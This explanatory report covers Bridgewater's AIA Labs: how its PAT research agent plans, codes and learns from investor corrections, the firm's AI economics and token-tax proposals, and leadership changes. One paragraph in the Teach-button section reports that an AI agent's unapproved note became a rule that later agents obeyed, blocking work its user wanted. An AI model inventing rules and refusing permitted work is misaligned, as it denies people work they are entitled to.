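Wallstreetcn gives the example of asking PAT whether the current conflict in the Middle East would repeat past oil supply shocks. A narrower, invented question makes the steps easier to follow: do the currencies of oil-importing countries fall after oil prices rise sharply?

The investor talks only to a chat agent, which discusses investments and never shows code, since most of the firm's investors aren't programmers. Its instructions include Bridgewater's jargon and step-by-step guides to common kinds of analysis. Investors can add to these instructions, and the builders found that investors were often better at writing them than the technical team.

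The chat agent starts with clarifying questions. It might ask which countries to include, how large an oil price rise counts as sharp, and whether to measure each currency against the dollar or against the currencies of its trading partners. The last choice can change the answer because the dollar may itself rise in an oil shock. Suppose the investor picks Japan, India, South Korea and Turkey, measures their currencies against the dollar over six months, and counts any oil price rise of at least 30% in three months.

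AIA Labs put a lot of work into this stage, including building benchmarks that separate good research questions from bad ones. The builders think human investors spend too little time planning, and the agent's questions make them plan more.

### Finding the right data

PAT can search millions of documents, including brokers' research, transcripts of company earnings calls and internal emails, and thousands more arrive every day. A separate database holds time series, which are figures recorded at regular intervals, such as the monthly price of oil. ZenML says there are tens of millions of series, while Wallstreetcn says billions, which may be a translation error. Some series come from outside Bridgewater, and others are the firm's own estimates, such as its projections of inflation.

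Standard search tools find series whose descriptions resemble the request and then reorder the results by relevance. That works badly when a database has many similar series for the yen. The builders therefore added a step in which PAT looks at the data, as a careful researcher would. It checks how often a series appears, which currency it uses and whether its values make sense. For example, a value of about 150 shows that a series counts yen per dollar, so a rise means a weaker yen. Assuming the opposite would reverse the result for Japan.

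Bridgewater says this step raised the accuracy of data search from about 50% to 90%. The improvement is larger for a whole analysis. The oil question needs five series, one for oil and one for each currency. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 59%. About four in ten such analyses would still have at least one wrong series, unless a later check or the investor caught it.

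### Writing code like a compiler

The builders' view is that "the plan is the analysis". Before PAT writes any code, its plan names every table that the analysis will produce, the columns in each one and the tables it depends on. A plan for the oil question could have five tasks in three layers:

```
Layer 1    A. Oil prices         B. Exchange rates
                 |                      |
Layer 2    C. Oil shocks         D. Six-month changes
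                  \                    /
Layer 3       E. Average change after a shock
```

Each task becomes roughly one Python function. The plan might specify that table C has one row per shock, with columns for the starting month and the size of the price rise. A language model can then write the code for E while other copies are still writing the code for C and D, because the plan already describes those tables.

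Weight, whose background is in compilers, treats code writing as a compiler problem. A compiler translates code from one programming language into another by fixed rules, so programmers can rely on it and seldom check its output. A typical coding agent decides each step as it goes, so two runs can proceed quite differently. PAT's coding agent receives a plan meant to be precise enough that any two runs will produce code that gives the same numbers.

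The comparison to a compiler is limited because English, unlike a programming language, doesn't define exactly what each instruction does. The "average change" in table E could be a mean or a median, and if the plan doesn't specify which, the model has to guess. PAT can behave like a compiler only when the plan specifies such choices, which helps explain why the builders accept a slow planning stage.

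The plan also saves time when PAT writes the code. Given the same plan and background information, PAT wrote code about four times faster than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Coding a plan with 20 tasks took about as long as coding one with three, because PAT writes all the functions at once. But the comparison leaves out planning time. If planning took six minutes and Claude Code then needed four to write the code, PAT would cut the total from ten minutes to seven.

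### Checks that no agent can skip

PAT runs the code for each task, compares the resulting table with the plan, and edits the code until the two match. In table C, for example, it could catch a missing date or a price rise of only 20%. It can't properly check E until C and D are ready, so it works through the layers in order and checks all the tasks in a layer at the same time. The number of rounds of checks therefore depends on the plan's longest chain of dependent tasks. The oil question needs three rounds, and ZenML says a 20-task plan needs four or five.

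Ordinary Python code starts every check, so a language model can't skip one. However, ZenML mentions "validation agents", which suggests that language models do at least some of the checking. If so, the software guarantees that each check runs, but not that its result is correct.

PAT also stores the intermediate tables, so if the investor renames the last chart, PAT reuses them and makes the change almost instantly. In Bridgewater's test, Claude Code reran the whole analysis instead.

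Before replying, PAT reviews its numbers and charts and fixes anything that looks wrong. PAT makes the charts in its report with the same software the firm's human investors use, and they can zoom in on a chart or send its data to other tools. Any new time series goes into the database that PAT searched at the start, where it is available to people and for later analyses.

### Why repeatable code can still be wrong

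When Bridgewater ran the same plan twice, the code was identical 95% of the time. It isn't clear whether this figure refers to whole plans or single tasks. If it refers to single tasks, all five tasks in the oil plan would match 77% of the time, and all the tasks in a 20-task plan only 36% of the time. But PAT doesn't need identical code, because two differently written programs can produce the same numbers.

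Repeatability makes the system easier to improve. If developers change an instruction and the result changes, they can be fairly sure that the new instruction was the cause, rather than randomness in the model's output.

It doesn't make the result correct, though. Suppose the plan defines an oil shock as any month in which the price is at least 30% higher than three months earlier. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the price met that test in August, September and October. Table C would list one war as three shocks, and table E would give it three times its proper weight. The code would follow the plan exactly, the checks would pass, and every repeat run would give the same misleading average.

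The AIA Forecaster's supervisor can use disagreement between runs to identify which facts to check. When two runs of PAT match, there is no disagreement to point to a possible error. Testing PAT's correctness would require comparing its results with those of experienced analysts who had answered the same questions independently. Bridgewater has published no such comparison and hasn't said what share of PAT's finished reports contain a serious error.

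The shared database makes that error rate matter more. ZenML writes that PAT's series are indistinguishable from those people upload. This is convenient, but an investor who later used the list of oil shocks might not know that a machine had made it or that it counted 1990 three times. A label showing where each series came from would reduce the risk, and Bridgewater may well have one, but the public accounts of PAT don't mention it.

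### Different access for different investors

Only some Bridgewater investors can see the firm's positions in every market. PAT has to be useful to all of them without leaking information between those who have this access and those who don't, so each user gets a separate version with its own background information and tools. This is safer than giving one model all the information and instructing it to withhold some of it, because a model can't reveal information it was never given.

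Keeping information separate is harder when the system also shares what it learns. If an investor corrects PAT during an analysis of confidential positions, the correction could reveal something about those positions to other users. A new series calculated from restricted data could also reveal information about that data, unless the same restrictions apply to the series. Bridgewater has not explained publicly how it handles either case.

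### The Teach button

PAT can learn in two ways. Agents in the background read finished conversations and look for mistakes, and investors can click a button marked "Teach" when they think PAT should have done better. Suppose the investor notices the three shocks in 1990, tells PAT to count them as one, and clicks the button. The process then has five steps:

1. An agent reads the conversation and suggests a lesson, such as "treat consecutive months of high oil prices as one shock".
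2. The investor edits the lesson or submits it as it is.
3. Another agent writes a test that the current version of PAT fails, which proves that the mistake is repeatable.
4. The agent changes PAT's instructions or the software around the model until PAT passes the new test, and then confirms that it still passes the old ones.
5. The team receives the proposed change as a message in the chat program Slack, and a person reviews it before it takes effect.

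The next investor who asks a similar question gets the improved version. Programmers have long worked this way, writing a failing test before they fix a fault. The method also makes lessons easier to correct than the training that AIA Labs used for its document model. Developers can read a lesson in written instructions or ordinary code and remove it if it is wrong, but they could not easily do this with a lesson stored among the billions of parameters of a trained model.

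The tests are better at preserving PAT's old abilities than at keeping it from learning a bad lesson. The new test uses the investor's correction as the right answer, so if the correction is wrong, PAT passes by making the same mistake. The wrong gold queries in BIRD caused a similar problem. A lesson can also be right for one question and wrong for another. An investor studying how long oil prices stay high needs each month counted separately, and the new rule would make that analysis wrong. The old tests would reveal the conflict only if one of them covered such a case.

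That leaves much of the responsibility with the person who reviews the change. ZenML points out that the talk didn't explain how the team settles conflicts between investors or stops harmful lessons from spreading. Bridgewater also hasn't said how many proposed changes the reviewers reject, which would give some idea of how closely reviewers read each one.

*What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026) describes how a bad lesson got into an AI research system outside Bridgewater that had analysed about twenty companies over one quarter. An AI agent wrote two sentences as a working thought, and they ended up in the record of the system's rules. Nobody had approved them, but nothing marked them as provisional, so later agents obeyed them. The supposed rule eventually blocked work that Lozovoy wanted done. PAT's human review should catch an unapproved rule like this one,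 provided every lesson goes through it. It is less certain to catch a rule that sounds sensible and that an investor has already approved.

### How the tools reach Pure Alpha

Bridgewater says that AIA Labs' tools flow back into Pure Alpha, the strategy that people direct, and PAT is the clearest public example. Investors, engineers and scientists built PAT together, working like a start-up inside the firm. The investors decided which research was worth doing, the engineers designed the system, and the scientists tested whether PAT's analyses were improving or only looked better.

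The two sides also share leaders. Jensen is managing chief investment officer of both AIA Labs and the Alpha Engine, which appears to be the group that does Pure Alpha's research. Aaron Linsky, the lab's first chief technology officer, now heads engineering for the Alpha Engine, and Bridgewater says his job is to extend the lab's capabilities across that group. Linsky told a Bloomberg conference in October 2026 that keeping autonomous agents from creating security or operational risks was still unsolved, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*.

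It is unknown whether PAT has made Bridgewater any money. The firm had put it into use only several months before the May talk, so Pure Alpha probably earned most of its 2025 return without it. PAT's effect on later returns would be hard to find even in the firm's private records. Bridgewater could much more easily measure the time PAT saves by giving the same questions to investors with and without it, but the firm has published no such results. Wallstreetcn claims less than Bridgewater does, saying that PAT can begin to produce results within minutes on work that used to take days or weeks.

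Greg Bond, the chief investment officer of Man Group, another large hedge fund firm, warned at the same October conference of "cognitive surrender", in which staff come to rely too heavily on AI. Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but to form the ideas themselves. Scepticism is especially important with PAT because its Teach button works only if investors still know enough, and check enough, to notice when PAT is wrong.

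## What the unit's leaders say about AI, the economy and policy

If PAT can do hours of an analyst's work in minutes, similar tools will probably change many other office jobs. AIA Labs has committed to studying how AI affects markets and society, and Bridgewater says using AI at scale gives the unit a "differentiated vantage point". Most of the published analysis comes from Greg Jensen, who helps run both the unit and the whole firm, so it isn't always clear which he is speaking for.

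### From cheap thinking to a resource grab

The starting point was a November 2023 paper, *Assessing the Implications of a Productivity Miracle*, in which Jensen, Simon and Moriarty asked what would happen if the cost of doing one more mental task fell close to zero. They thought the odds of this were rising for many economically important tasks, and their extreme scenario was "explosive growth". They cited what AIA Labs was seeing first-hand, but the paper was Bridgewater research rather than the unit's.

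In 2024 Jensen and colleagues wrote two papers on investment in AI, which Bridgewater summarises in *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its work on the subject. In May he expected AI investment to affect the business cycle well before many companies used AI productively. In September he argued that the greatest bubbles need a transformational technology and favourable economic conditions. He believed that both were now present and that the AI bubble was therefore still to come.

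Sekhon, the unit's chief scientist, gave a video presentation in October 2024. Bridgewater advertised it as a framework for working out where AI was and where it was going, which would also resolve "a key paradox" in the field. The firm's description doesn't explain the framework or the paradox. The paradox could be the gap Jensen's papers describe between heavy investment in AI and little productive use of it, or the fact that language models could pass difficult exams but fail at simple tasks.

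The two founders wrote a note together in November 2025, when Google released its Gemini 3 model. (Sekhon joined Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, four months later.) Jensen signed with his title at the firm and Sekhon with his at the unit, so the note represents both organizations. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Bridgewater Research*, they saw the release as the start of a more aggressive race for computing power, energy and infrastructure. Presumably they reasoned that a much better model from one company shows its rivals that more computing power still leads to progress.

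Jensen made the same argument to Bridgewater's clients. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Shifting*, he wrote that a wave of huge deals by OpenAI had set off a "resource grab", which pushed the other big companies to raise their own spending plans. He thought they would stop only if they no longer believed their goal was attainable, and that a fall in their share prices would not be enough. In a later letter, *How We’re Processing AI’s More Dangerous Phase*, he expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $650 billion in 2026, up 59% from $410 billion in 2025.

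### The warning of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, Jensen told clients on AIA Labs' quarterly call that this phase might be ending. The unit's research page lists the recording. According to Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), he expected models to keep improving but saw three threats to the leading AI companies' revenue growth: regulation, trouble getting customers to adopt the technology, and competition from cheaper models. He also said the companies faced a "looming crunch for capital".

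A made-up company shows how slower revenue growth could cause such a crunch. It has $30 billion in revenue, spends $60 billion and raises the other $30 billion from investors. Next year it plans to spend $100 billion. If revenue doubles to $60 billion, it needs $40 billion from investors. If revenue grows by only a third, to $40 billion, it needs $60 billion from investors just as its growth has disappointed them. This could happen even if the company's models kept improving.

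AIA Labs had provided some evidence for the point about cheaper models a month earlier, with its document-sorting model. Firms that train similar models buy less from the leading AI companies.

The day before the call, Jensen and Bridgewater's other two chief investment officers had sent clients a note giving the firm's view. Basil reported for Reuters that they considered regulation crucial for preventing harm but warned that it could also destabilise AI investment by lowering returns or making the future harder to predict. Bridgewater's *Taking Stock of the New Paradigm* describes AI as mainly a dollar economy, in which foreigners save their AI profits in dollars and so help to finance America's external deficit.

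### The policy paper

A week later, Jensen called for regulation in *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*, which he wrote with Nir Bar Dea, the chief executive, and two colleagues, Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario. The paper came out on August 4, 2026, according to Bridgewater's *Research & Insights*, but the trade press didn't take up its proposals until October. It is a Bridgewater paper, and AIA Labs doesn't list it among its own research.

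The paper warns of widespread social disruption and catastrophic accidents. Jensen was fairly mild about disruption in the near term. In *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, he saw "a relatively balanced employment picture" but called job losses from AI one of the most plausible risks to the economy. He has been much blunter about accidents. Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA* (2026), a Bloomberg story about his appearance on the podcast Odd Lots in September, ran online under a headline saying that AI would kill people before anyone could control it.

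The most unusual proposal is a "token tax". Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies already charge many customers by the token. The proposed rate is 35%, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*, which relays a New York Post report. The government would use the revenue to buy shares in leading AI companies and give those shares to citizens.

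Bridgewater also argues that work done by AI shouldn't have a tax advantage over work done by people. An American employer who pays a worker $100,000 owes about $7,650 in payroll tax, and the worker pays the same amount plus income tax. A company that replaces the worker with software owes no payroll tax on the software.

The token tax would narrow this advantage, but it would be better at raising money than at protecting workers, because it would change an employer's decision only where AI already cost nearly as much as the worker. If AI did the same work for $10,000, the tax would raise the cost to $13,500, still far below the $107,650 that the worker costs. If AI cost $90,000, the tax would make it more expensive than the worker.

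Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has also proposed a bill to create such a tax, and Bill Gates has suggested taxing tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, which excerpts an interview with Casar. Casar's proposal differs from Bridgewater's mainly in how the government would spend the money. His tax would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. That would create work for people who had lost their jobs, whereas Bridgewater's version would make them part-owners of the companies responsible. Bunn and Muresiano (2026) oppose any special tax, arguing in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, published two months before Bridgewater's paper, that the tax code doesn't need an "apocalypse clause".

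### How much spending the estimate assumes

Bridgewater estimates that the tax could raise as much as $600 billion "by 2030". The press reports don't specify whether this means $600 billion in the year 2030 or the total up to then, and the difference is large. Either way, the taxed spending is the revenue divided by the rate:

$600 billion / 0.35 ≈ $1.7 trillion

This assumes the tax is added to the seller's price, as American sales taxes are, so a $100 bill for AI becomes $135. The table shows how much customers would spend on AI before tax in 2030 if the tax began in 2027.

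| Meaning of "$600 billion by 2030" | Tax raised in 2030 | AI spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion in 2030 alone | $600 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Total for 2027 to 2030, with spending doubling each year | $320 billion | $914 billion |
| Total for 2027 to 2030, with equal spending each year | $150 billion | $429 billion |

If the figure is yearly, Americans would spend the equivalent of about 5% of today's economy on AI, more than two and a half times what the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026. That is conceivable, because companies that invest $650 billion a year need revenue on a similar scale to recover their money. But it assumes that the boom pays off, and Jensen warned in July that revenue growth might slow. The phrase "as much as" suggests that $600 billion is the optimistic end of a range.

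Shared among about 340 million Americans, $600 billion comes to roughly $1,750 each. That could grow into meaningful savings if people received that much in shares every year, but it would hardly make up for a lost job if it were the total for four years. Bridgewater also mentions using the revenue to cut taxes on workers and to support people whose jobs AI has taken, which would leave less money to buy shares.

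### The difficulty of counting tokens

HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) reports two objections from critics, one of which is that metering AI usage for tax purposes may be impractical. Metering is easy when a company sells tokens at a listed price, but harder when AI is one feature of an office program with a single monthly fee, because somebody has to decide how much of the fee is for AI.

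Open-weight models are even harder to tax. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers buys no tokens, and a firm that rents processors pays by the hour rather than by the token. If the tax didn't cover these models, firms would have another reason to switch to them, and the tax would raise less revenue.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI’s Economic Risks*, are more optimistic about enforcement. They would add the tax at the point of sale and enforce it through existing systems for overseeing computing power. They also argue that taxing AI where people use it, rather than where its computers are, would stop companies avoiding the tax by moving their data centres abroad. Their argument is convincing for large commercial services, whose data centres are hard to hide, but less so for a small open-weight model on an office server.

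### Buying shares for citizens

Jensen prefers shares to a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, because shares would give people a larger part in the economy and leave politicians less control over when and how benefits are paid. Shares also work as a kind of insurance. If AI takes a person's job and AI companies profit as a result, the shares gain value when the person's wages stop. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares may be worthless, but the person probably still has a job.

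The insurance fails if AI replaces workers without making its developers rich. That could happen if cheaper models cut into the leading companies' revenue, a threat Jensen warned about in July. Strong competition would pass most of the gains to AI's users, and citizens could lose their wages while holding shares in companies with thin profits. Shares in the whole stock market would protect them better, because the market includes many of the companies that use AI. But even those holdings would be concentrated. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* notes that a handful of large technology companies with major AI businesses already make up more than 40% of the S&P 500.

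Politicians would also keep more control than Jensen suggests, because they would have to decide which companies count as leading and whether people could sell their shares immediately. If people could sell immediately, many would treat the grant as cash.

The critics also object that making the government buy AI shares amounts to more public support for the industry. Money spent on new shares would go to the companies and ease the capital crunch that Jensen predicted, while money spent on existing shares would go to current shareholders. Selling a share at a fair price is not a subsidy, and the money would come from a tax on the companies' own products, but a buyer that has to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a few companies is unlikely to get a fair price. Congress could avoid this problem by letting the companies pay the tax in new shares.

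The press accounts include no reply from Bridgewater to either objection. Jensen and Bar Dea did answer people who doubt that AI needs any new rules, in an October essay for The Economist that Bridgewater lists among its recent work.

### Supervision and staff interviews

Jensen has also suggested closer supervision for any company that controls more than about 5% of American or global AI computing capacity. He compares this to the treatment of systemically important banks, whose failure could bring down others. Regulators test whether those banks could survive a crisis and make them hold more capital. Far fewer than 19 companies would exceed the 5% global threshold.

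The rule would need to define control. When Bridgewater uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon provides the computers and Anthropic provides the model. A rule that counted only the owners of computers might put Amazon under supervision but not Anthropic. A company's share of capacity also measures its economic power better than the danger it poses, because a company with 4% could still build a dangerous model. The proposal makes most sense as an answer to Jensen's other worry, that a few companies could soon control much of the world's computing power.

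Under the remaining proposal, government officials would regularly interview employees of AI laboratories about the risks of new models and what the laboratories were doing about them. Engineers may tell officials about problems that their company plays down in written reports. The interviews would work only if the engineers could speak without risking their jobs and the officials knew enough to ask good questions.

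### Who stands to gain

Bridgewater has discussed its ideas informally with policymakers from both parties. It acknowledges that the taxes and rules it proposes would apply to it, and a firm that rents language models would certainly pay the token tax. But it also invests in AI companies, and observers told the New York Post that a smoother, less contested spread of AI could benefit those investments. Bridgewater could also profit from a fall in AI shares by selling short. Its financial interest in any policy therefore depends on positions it doesn't publish.

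Jensen has a more personal interest, as an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic. A 35% tax would probably reduce the two companies' sales, and supervision would add to their expenses, so he is partly arguing against his own financial interest. But the share purchases would add an enormous new buyer for the kind of shares he bought early. The size of his remaining stakes doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much either effect would matter to him.

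## Sekhon's move to Google DeepMind and the unit since

On March 18, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, announced on LinkedIn that Jasjeet Sekhon would be the company's chief strategy officer. Sekhon, who co-founded AIA Labs with Jensen, gave up his posts as Bridgewater's chief scientist and head of AI and joined Bridgewater's board. Eight months later he left Google for Anthropic. AIA Labs now has a chief research officer and has kept publishing, though some of that work began while Sekhon was still there.

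### The job at Google

Hassabis wrote that Sekhon would "partner with me on strategy cutting across research, commercialization, policy and more", according to CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*. Business Today quotes him as calling Sekhon "uniquely experienced" for the role because of his work at Bridgewater. (Some aggregator sites date the move to 2025. That can't be right, because the Reuters report of the appointment gives Pure Alpha's return for the whole of 2025.)

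Sekhon gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, as his reason for moving. He called Google DeepMind "the frontier lab best positioned to develop AGI safely to empower humans". In the same post he said he had been drawn to Bridgewater because markets are "the ultimate game" and can never become too easy to be a useful test of AI. If he saw investing largely as a way to develop and test general AI, a laboratory that builds it directly was a natural next step. But the post is weak evidence of his full reasons, because people announcing a new job seldom say what was wrong with the old one.

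Sekhon had joined Google DeepMind to work on strategy with Hassabis. Soon afterward, in August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, replaced him. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes this as one of a series of departures and changes at Google. Sekhon left about three months after the change.

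He announced the move on X on November 16, according to Jiemian News's *Google DeepMind's Chief Strategy Officer Joins Anthropic* (2026). Cailian Press's *Google DeepMind Strategy Chief Jasjeet Sekhon Jumps to Anthropic* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the hire. Sekhon described his new work as getting Claude to practise epistemic rigour, presumably meaning that Claude should weigh evidence carefully and be accurate about how sure it is. This is close to the problem AIA Labs had tackled with its forecaster. The reports give no reason for his leaving the company he had described in March as the best positioned.

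### What Sekhon did at AIA Labs

Sen, who reported the Google appointment for Reuters, writes that Sekhon had no investing responsibilities but doesn't give a source. The claim fits Bridgewater's own descriptions of its staff, in which other people make the investment decisions. Sen also credits Sekhon with a key role in building AIA Labs and names Jensen as its leader.

Sen's statement most likely means that Sekhon didn't run AIA Macro or answer for its returns, but he may still have had a large influence on what it bought. At most hedge funds, a scientist without investing responsibilities would have little to do with the trades. Research and trading are harder to separate at AIA Macro, where, according to Bridgewater, AI tools generate the investment logic. If a research group changed a model to give less weight to data from before 1980, for example, the fund might sell billions of dollars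 of bonds without anyone in the group approving a trade.

Sekhon's clearest contribution to the unit's published research is the AIA Forecaster paper. Much of his work on causal inference is also public, and Bridgewater says machine-learning platforms at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix include his methods. AIA Labs can therefore keep using his published techniques, but his judgment about which research to pursue is harder to replace.

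### Who runs the unit now

Bridgewater's job advert *Senior Product Engineer, AIA Labs*, which was online six days before the announcement, named Jensen and Sekhon as the team's leaders. A version dated May 9, *Senior Product Engineer, AIA Labs* (2026), named only Jensen. Both described the same mission and offered a senior engineer total compensation of $1 million to $1.5 million a year, so the unit was still willing to spend heavily on the same project after Sekhon left.

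Bridgewater doesn't seem to have named a new chief scientist. The closest equivalent is Theo Saarinen, who joined AIA Labs full time as a senior research scientist in 2023 and became its chief research officer in 2026. Bridgewater gives only the year of that appointment, so he may have started before Sekhon left. The firm says he leads the unit's research agenda, which focuses on "long-term scientific bets", so he probably does much of what a chief scientist would do. Sekhon was also head of AI for the whole firm, and nobody appears to have taken over that title.

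Jensen remains in charge as managing chief investment officer and sits on the board, according to Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen*. The word "managing" was already in the March advert, so the title wasn't a response to Sekhon's departure. He has a great deal of other work, including guest essays on AI that he and Nir Bar Dea wrote for The New York Times and The Economist in August and October 2026. With one founder gone and the other busy, the unit must rely heavily on the people just below them.

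Most of those people were already there. Jensen asked Nina Lozinski to help launch the unit in 2023, when she was 27. It has grown from six people to more than 50 under her leadership, according to Bridgewater's *Aspen Institute Selects Nina Lozinski for Its 2026 Technology Leaders Initiative*. Her earlier profile, Bridgewater's *Nina Lozinski*, shows that by December 2025 she was co-head of AI and machine-learning investment strategy and jointly led the unit's decisions on investment research. She has kept the title since.

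Oliver Simon leads AIA's investment strategy. Bridgewater's *Oliver Simon* gives his title as "Head" of that function, which Lozinski co-heads, and the firm doesn't explain how they divide the work. He was a risk manager for interest rate options at Morgan Stanley before he joined Bridgewater, where he has led research into trading costs. Simon and Lozinski run the investing side, which Sekhon reportedly never ran, and this is probably the main reason to expect his move to have little immediate effect on the fund.

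Aaron Linsky, the founding technology chief, was the other prominent member of the unit's original leadership to leave, but he stayed at Bridgewater and moved to the Alpha Engine. Bridgewater's *Aaron Linsky* gives neither a date nor a reason for the move. He may have moved before Sekhon left, and there seems to be no evidence that one departure caused the other.

Rohan Alur and Daniel Kang are the most visible researchers in the work published since March. Alur, the first author of the AIA Forecaster paper, worked closely with Sekhon in Bridgewater's early machine-learning group before starting a doctorate at MIT. He is an author of the studies on financial documents and on generalisation. Kang is an author of all four technical studies that AIA Labs posted between June and August. Bridgewater doesn't describe either of them as Sekhon's successor. Their work suggests that the unit's research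 never depended on one scientist, although Alur's history shows how much Sekhon's influence could continue after he left.

### The work published since March

AIA Labs' research page lists only one item from before the announcement, the AIA Forecaster, and six from May to August 2026. Five of the six describe research or tools, and the other is Jensen's July talk to clients. The work may be much older than its publication dates, so the increase in releases doesn't necessarily mean the unit became more active. Details in the studies give a better idea of when the work was done.

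| Work | Posted or published | Clue to when the work took place |
|---|---|---|
| PAT | May 19 | Investors had used it for several months before the May talk |
| Financial documents | June 30 | Tests included models released in April and May |
| Generalisation bounds | July 20 | Used a method published in 2026 |
| Wrong labels in RLVR | August 3 | No clear clue |
| Text-to-SQL | August 27 | First version of the paper dates from March; later tests included models from mid-2026 |
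| Logically consistent forecasts | 2026 | Tests used questions from mid-2026 |

PAT is some evidence that the unit can maintain its existing tools without Sekhon. It was still in daily use in July, according to Wallstreetcn, and a research tool that depends on changing databases and language models would soon become less useful without maintenance. PAT is weaker evidence of what else the unit can do without him, because much of its development must have taken place while he was chief scientist.

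The forecasting study is stronger evidence because it tested its model on questions from mid-2026, after Sekhon had left. The document study's comparisons with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also came after his departure, but running a new model on an existing test may take only a day. Choosing the problem and collecting thousands of labels takes months, and that work could well have happened under Sekhon.

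In early December, the newest item on Bridgewater's page for the unit was dated August 27. The three-month gap isn't alarming, since more than six months passed between the AIA Forecaster and the next item. The page is also incomplete, as it leaves out the study of logically consistent forecasts.

The unit's stated approach hasn't changed either. The page still calls causal reasoning "our foundation". In September, Jensen discussed the unit with The Information, a technology news site. Bridgewater's summary of the interview describes a "reasoning-first AI investor with human-driven risk controls".

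A loss of scientific leadership would probably show up slowly, because a unit can spend a year or two finishing projects that its old chief scientist started, and its results will look healthy during that time. AIA Labs' ability to start promising new research in 2027 and beyond will be a better test. Outsiders may not see that research, because a hedge fund has the most reason to keep its most valuable work secret.

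### Why the returns can't settle it

AIA Macro has done well since Sekhon left, but its public record since then is short. The published gain of 8.1% for the first half of 2026 includes the eleven weeks before the announcement. The third quarter, with an implied gain of 7.7%, is the only period in the public figures that falls entirely after it. At the fund's apparent target volatility of 15% a year, a quarter's return can easily be 7.5 points above or below average, so one good quarter could be luck.

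Suppose his departure really did lower the fund's expected return by five percentage points a year, which would be a disaster for a fund that charges for skill. Even if clients knew exactly what it would have earned with him, the drop would reach two standard errors only after

T = (2 × 15 / 5)² = 36 years.

The third-quarter trades also came from systems that the unit had built mostly, perhaps entirely, before March. Bridgewater could learn more by testing whether new models predict the same events better than the models they replace, but it hasn't published any such comparison.

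### A Google executive on Bridgewater's board

A board of directors oversees a company's managers and approves its largest decisions, but doesn't normally choose trades. Sekhon's seat meant Bridgewater could still draw on his advice after he left AIA Labs. It also meant that an executive of one of the world's largest AI companies sat on the board of a firm that invests based on what it expects such companies to do.

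Google's spending plans show how this could cause trouble. Google had told investors that it would spend between $175 billion and $185 billion on infrastructure and equipment in 2026, and Bridgewater was publishing its own forecasts of that spending. If Google privately decided to spend $220 billion, the share prices of chipmakers and power companies could rise when the news came out. American law generally forbids trading on such important information before it is public. Even if Sekhon never revealed the number, an offhand remark in a board discussion about AI investment could hint at the change.

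Information could also flow from Bridgewater to Google. AIA Labs has used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of Google's main rivals, and a Bridgewater director might learn what the firm pays for them or where they fail.

Policy was another possible source of conflict. Sekhon's job at Google DeepMind included policy, and in August Bridgewater called for a tax on AI use and closer supervision of companies with a large share of computing capacity. Both would probably have applied to Google. It isn't public whether Sekhon discussed the proposals with either company, or whether he was still a director when they came out.

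Companies usually handle such conflicts with simple rules. A director can skip discussions of sensitive subjects and not receive the papers about them, and lawyers can stop the firm from trading a particular company's shares. Neither Bridgewater nor Google seems to have disclosed any safeguards for Sekhon's case. The application form attached to Bridgewater's March advert asks engineering candidates whether they sit on a public company's board or work for a competitor, so it would be surprising if the firm had no rules for directors. But private companies rarely publish such rules, and the lack of disclosure is not evidence that anyone misused information.

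The latest public confirmation of the board seat is from June 15, when Bridgewater wrote that Sekhon "serves on" its board. The November reports of his move to Anthropic, including Yicai's *Google DeepMind Chief Strategy Officer Jasjeet Sekhon Joins Anthropic* (2026), don't mention the seat. If he is still a director, the conflict of interest now involves Anthropic. Bridgewater has built tools on Claude, and Jensen, who is also on the board, was one of Anthropic's first investors. If the board had to approve a large contract with Anthropic, at least one director would work for that company and another might own part of it.
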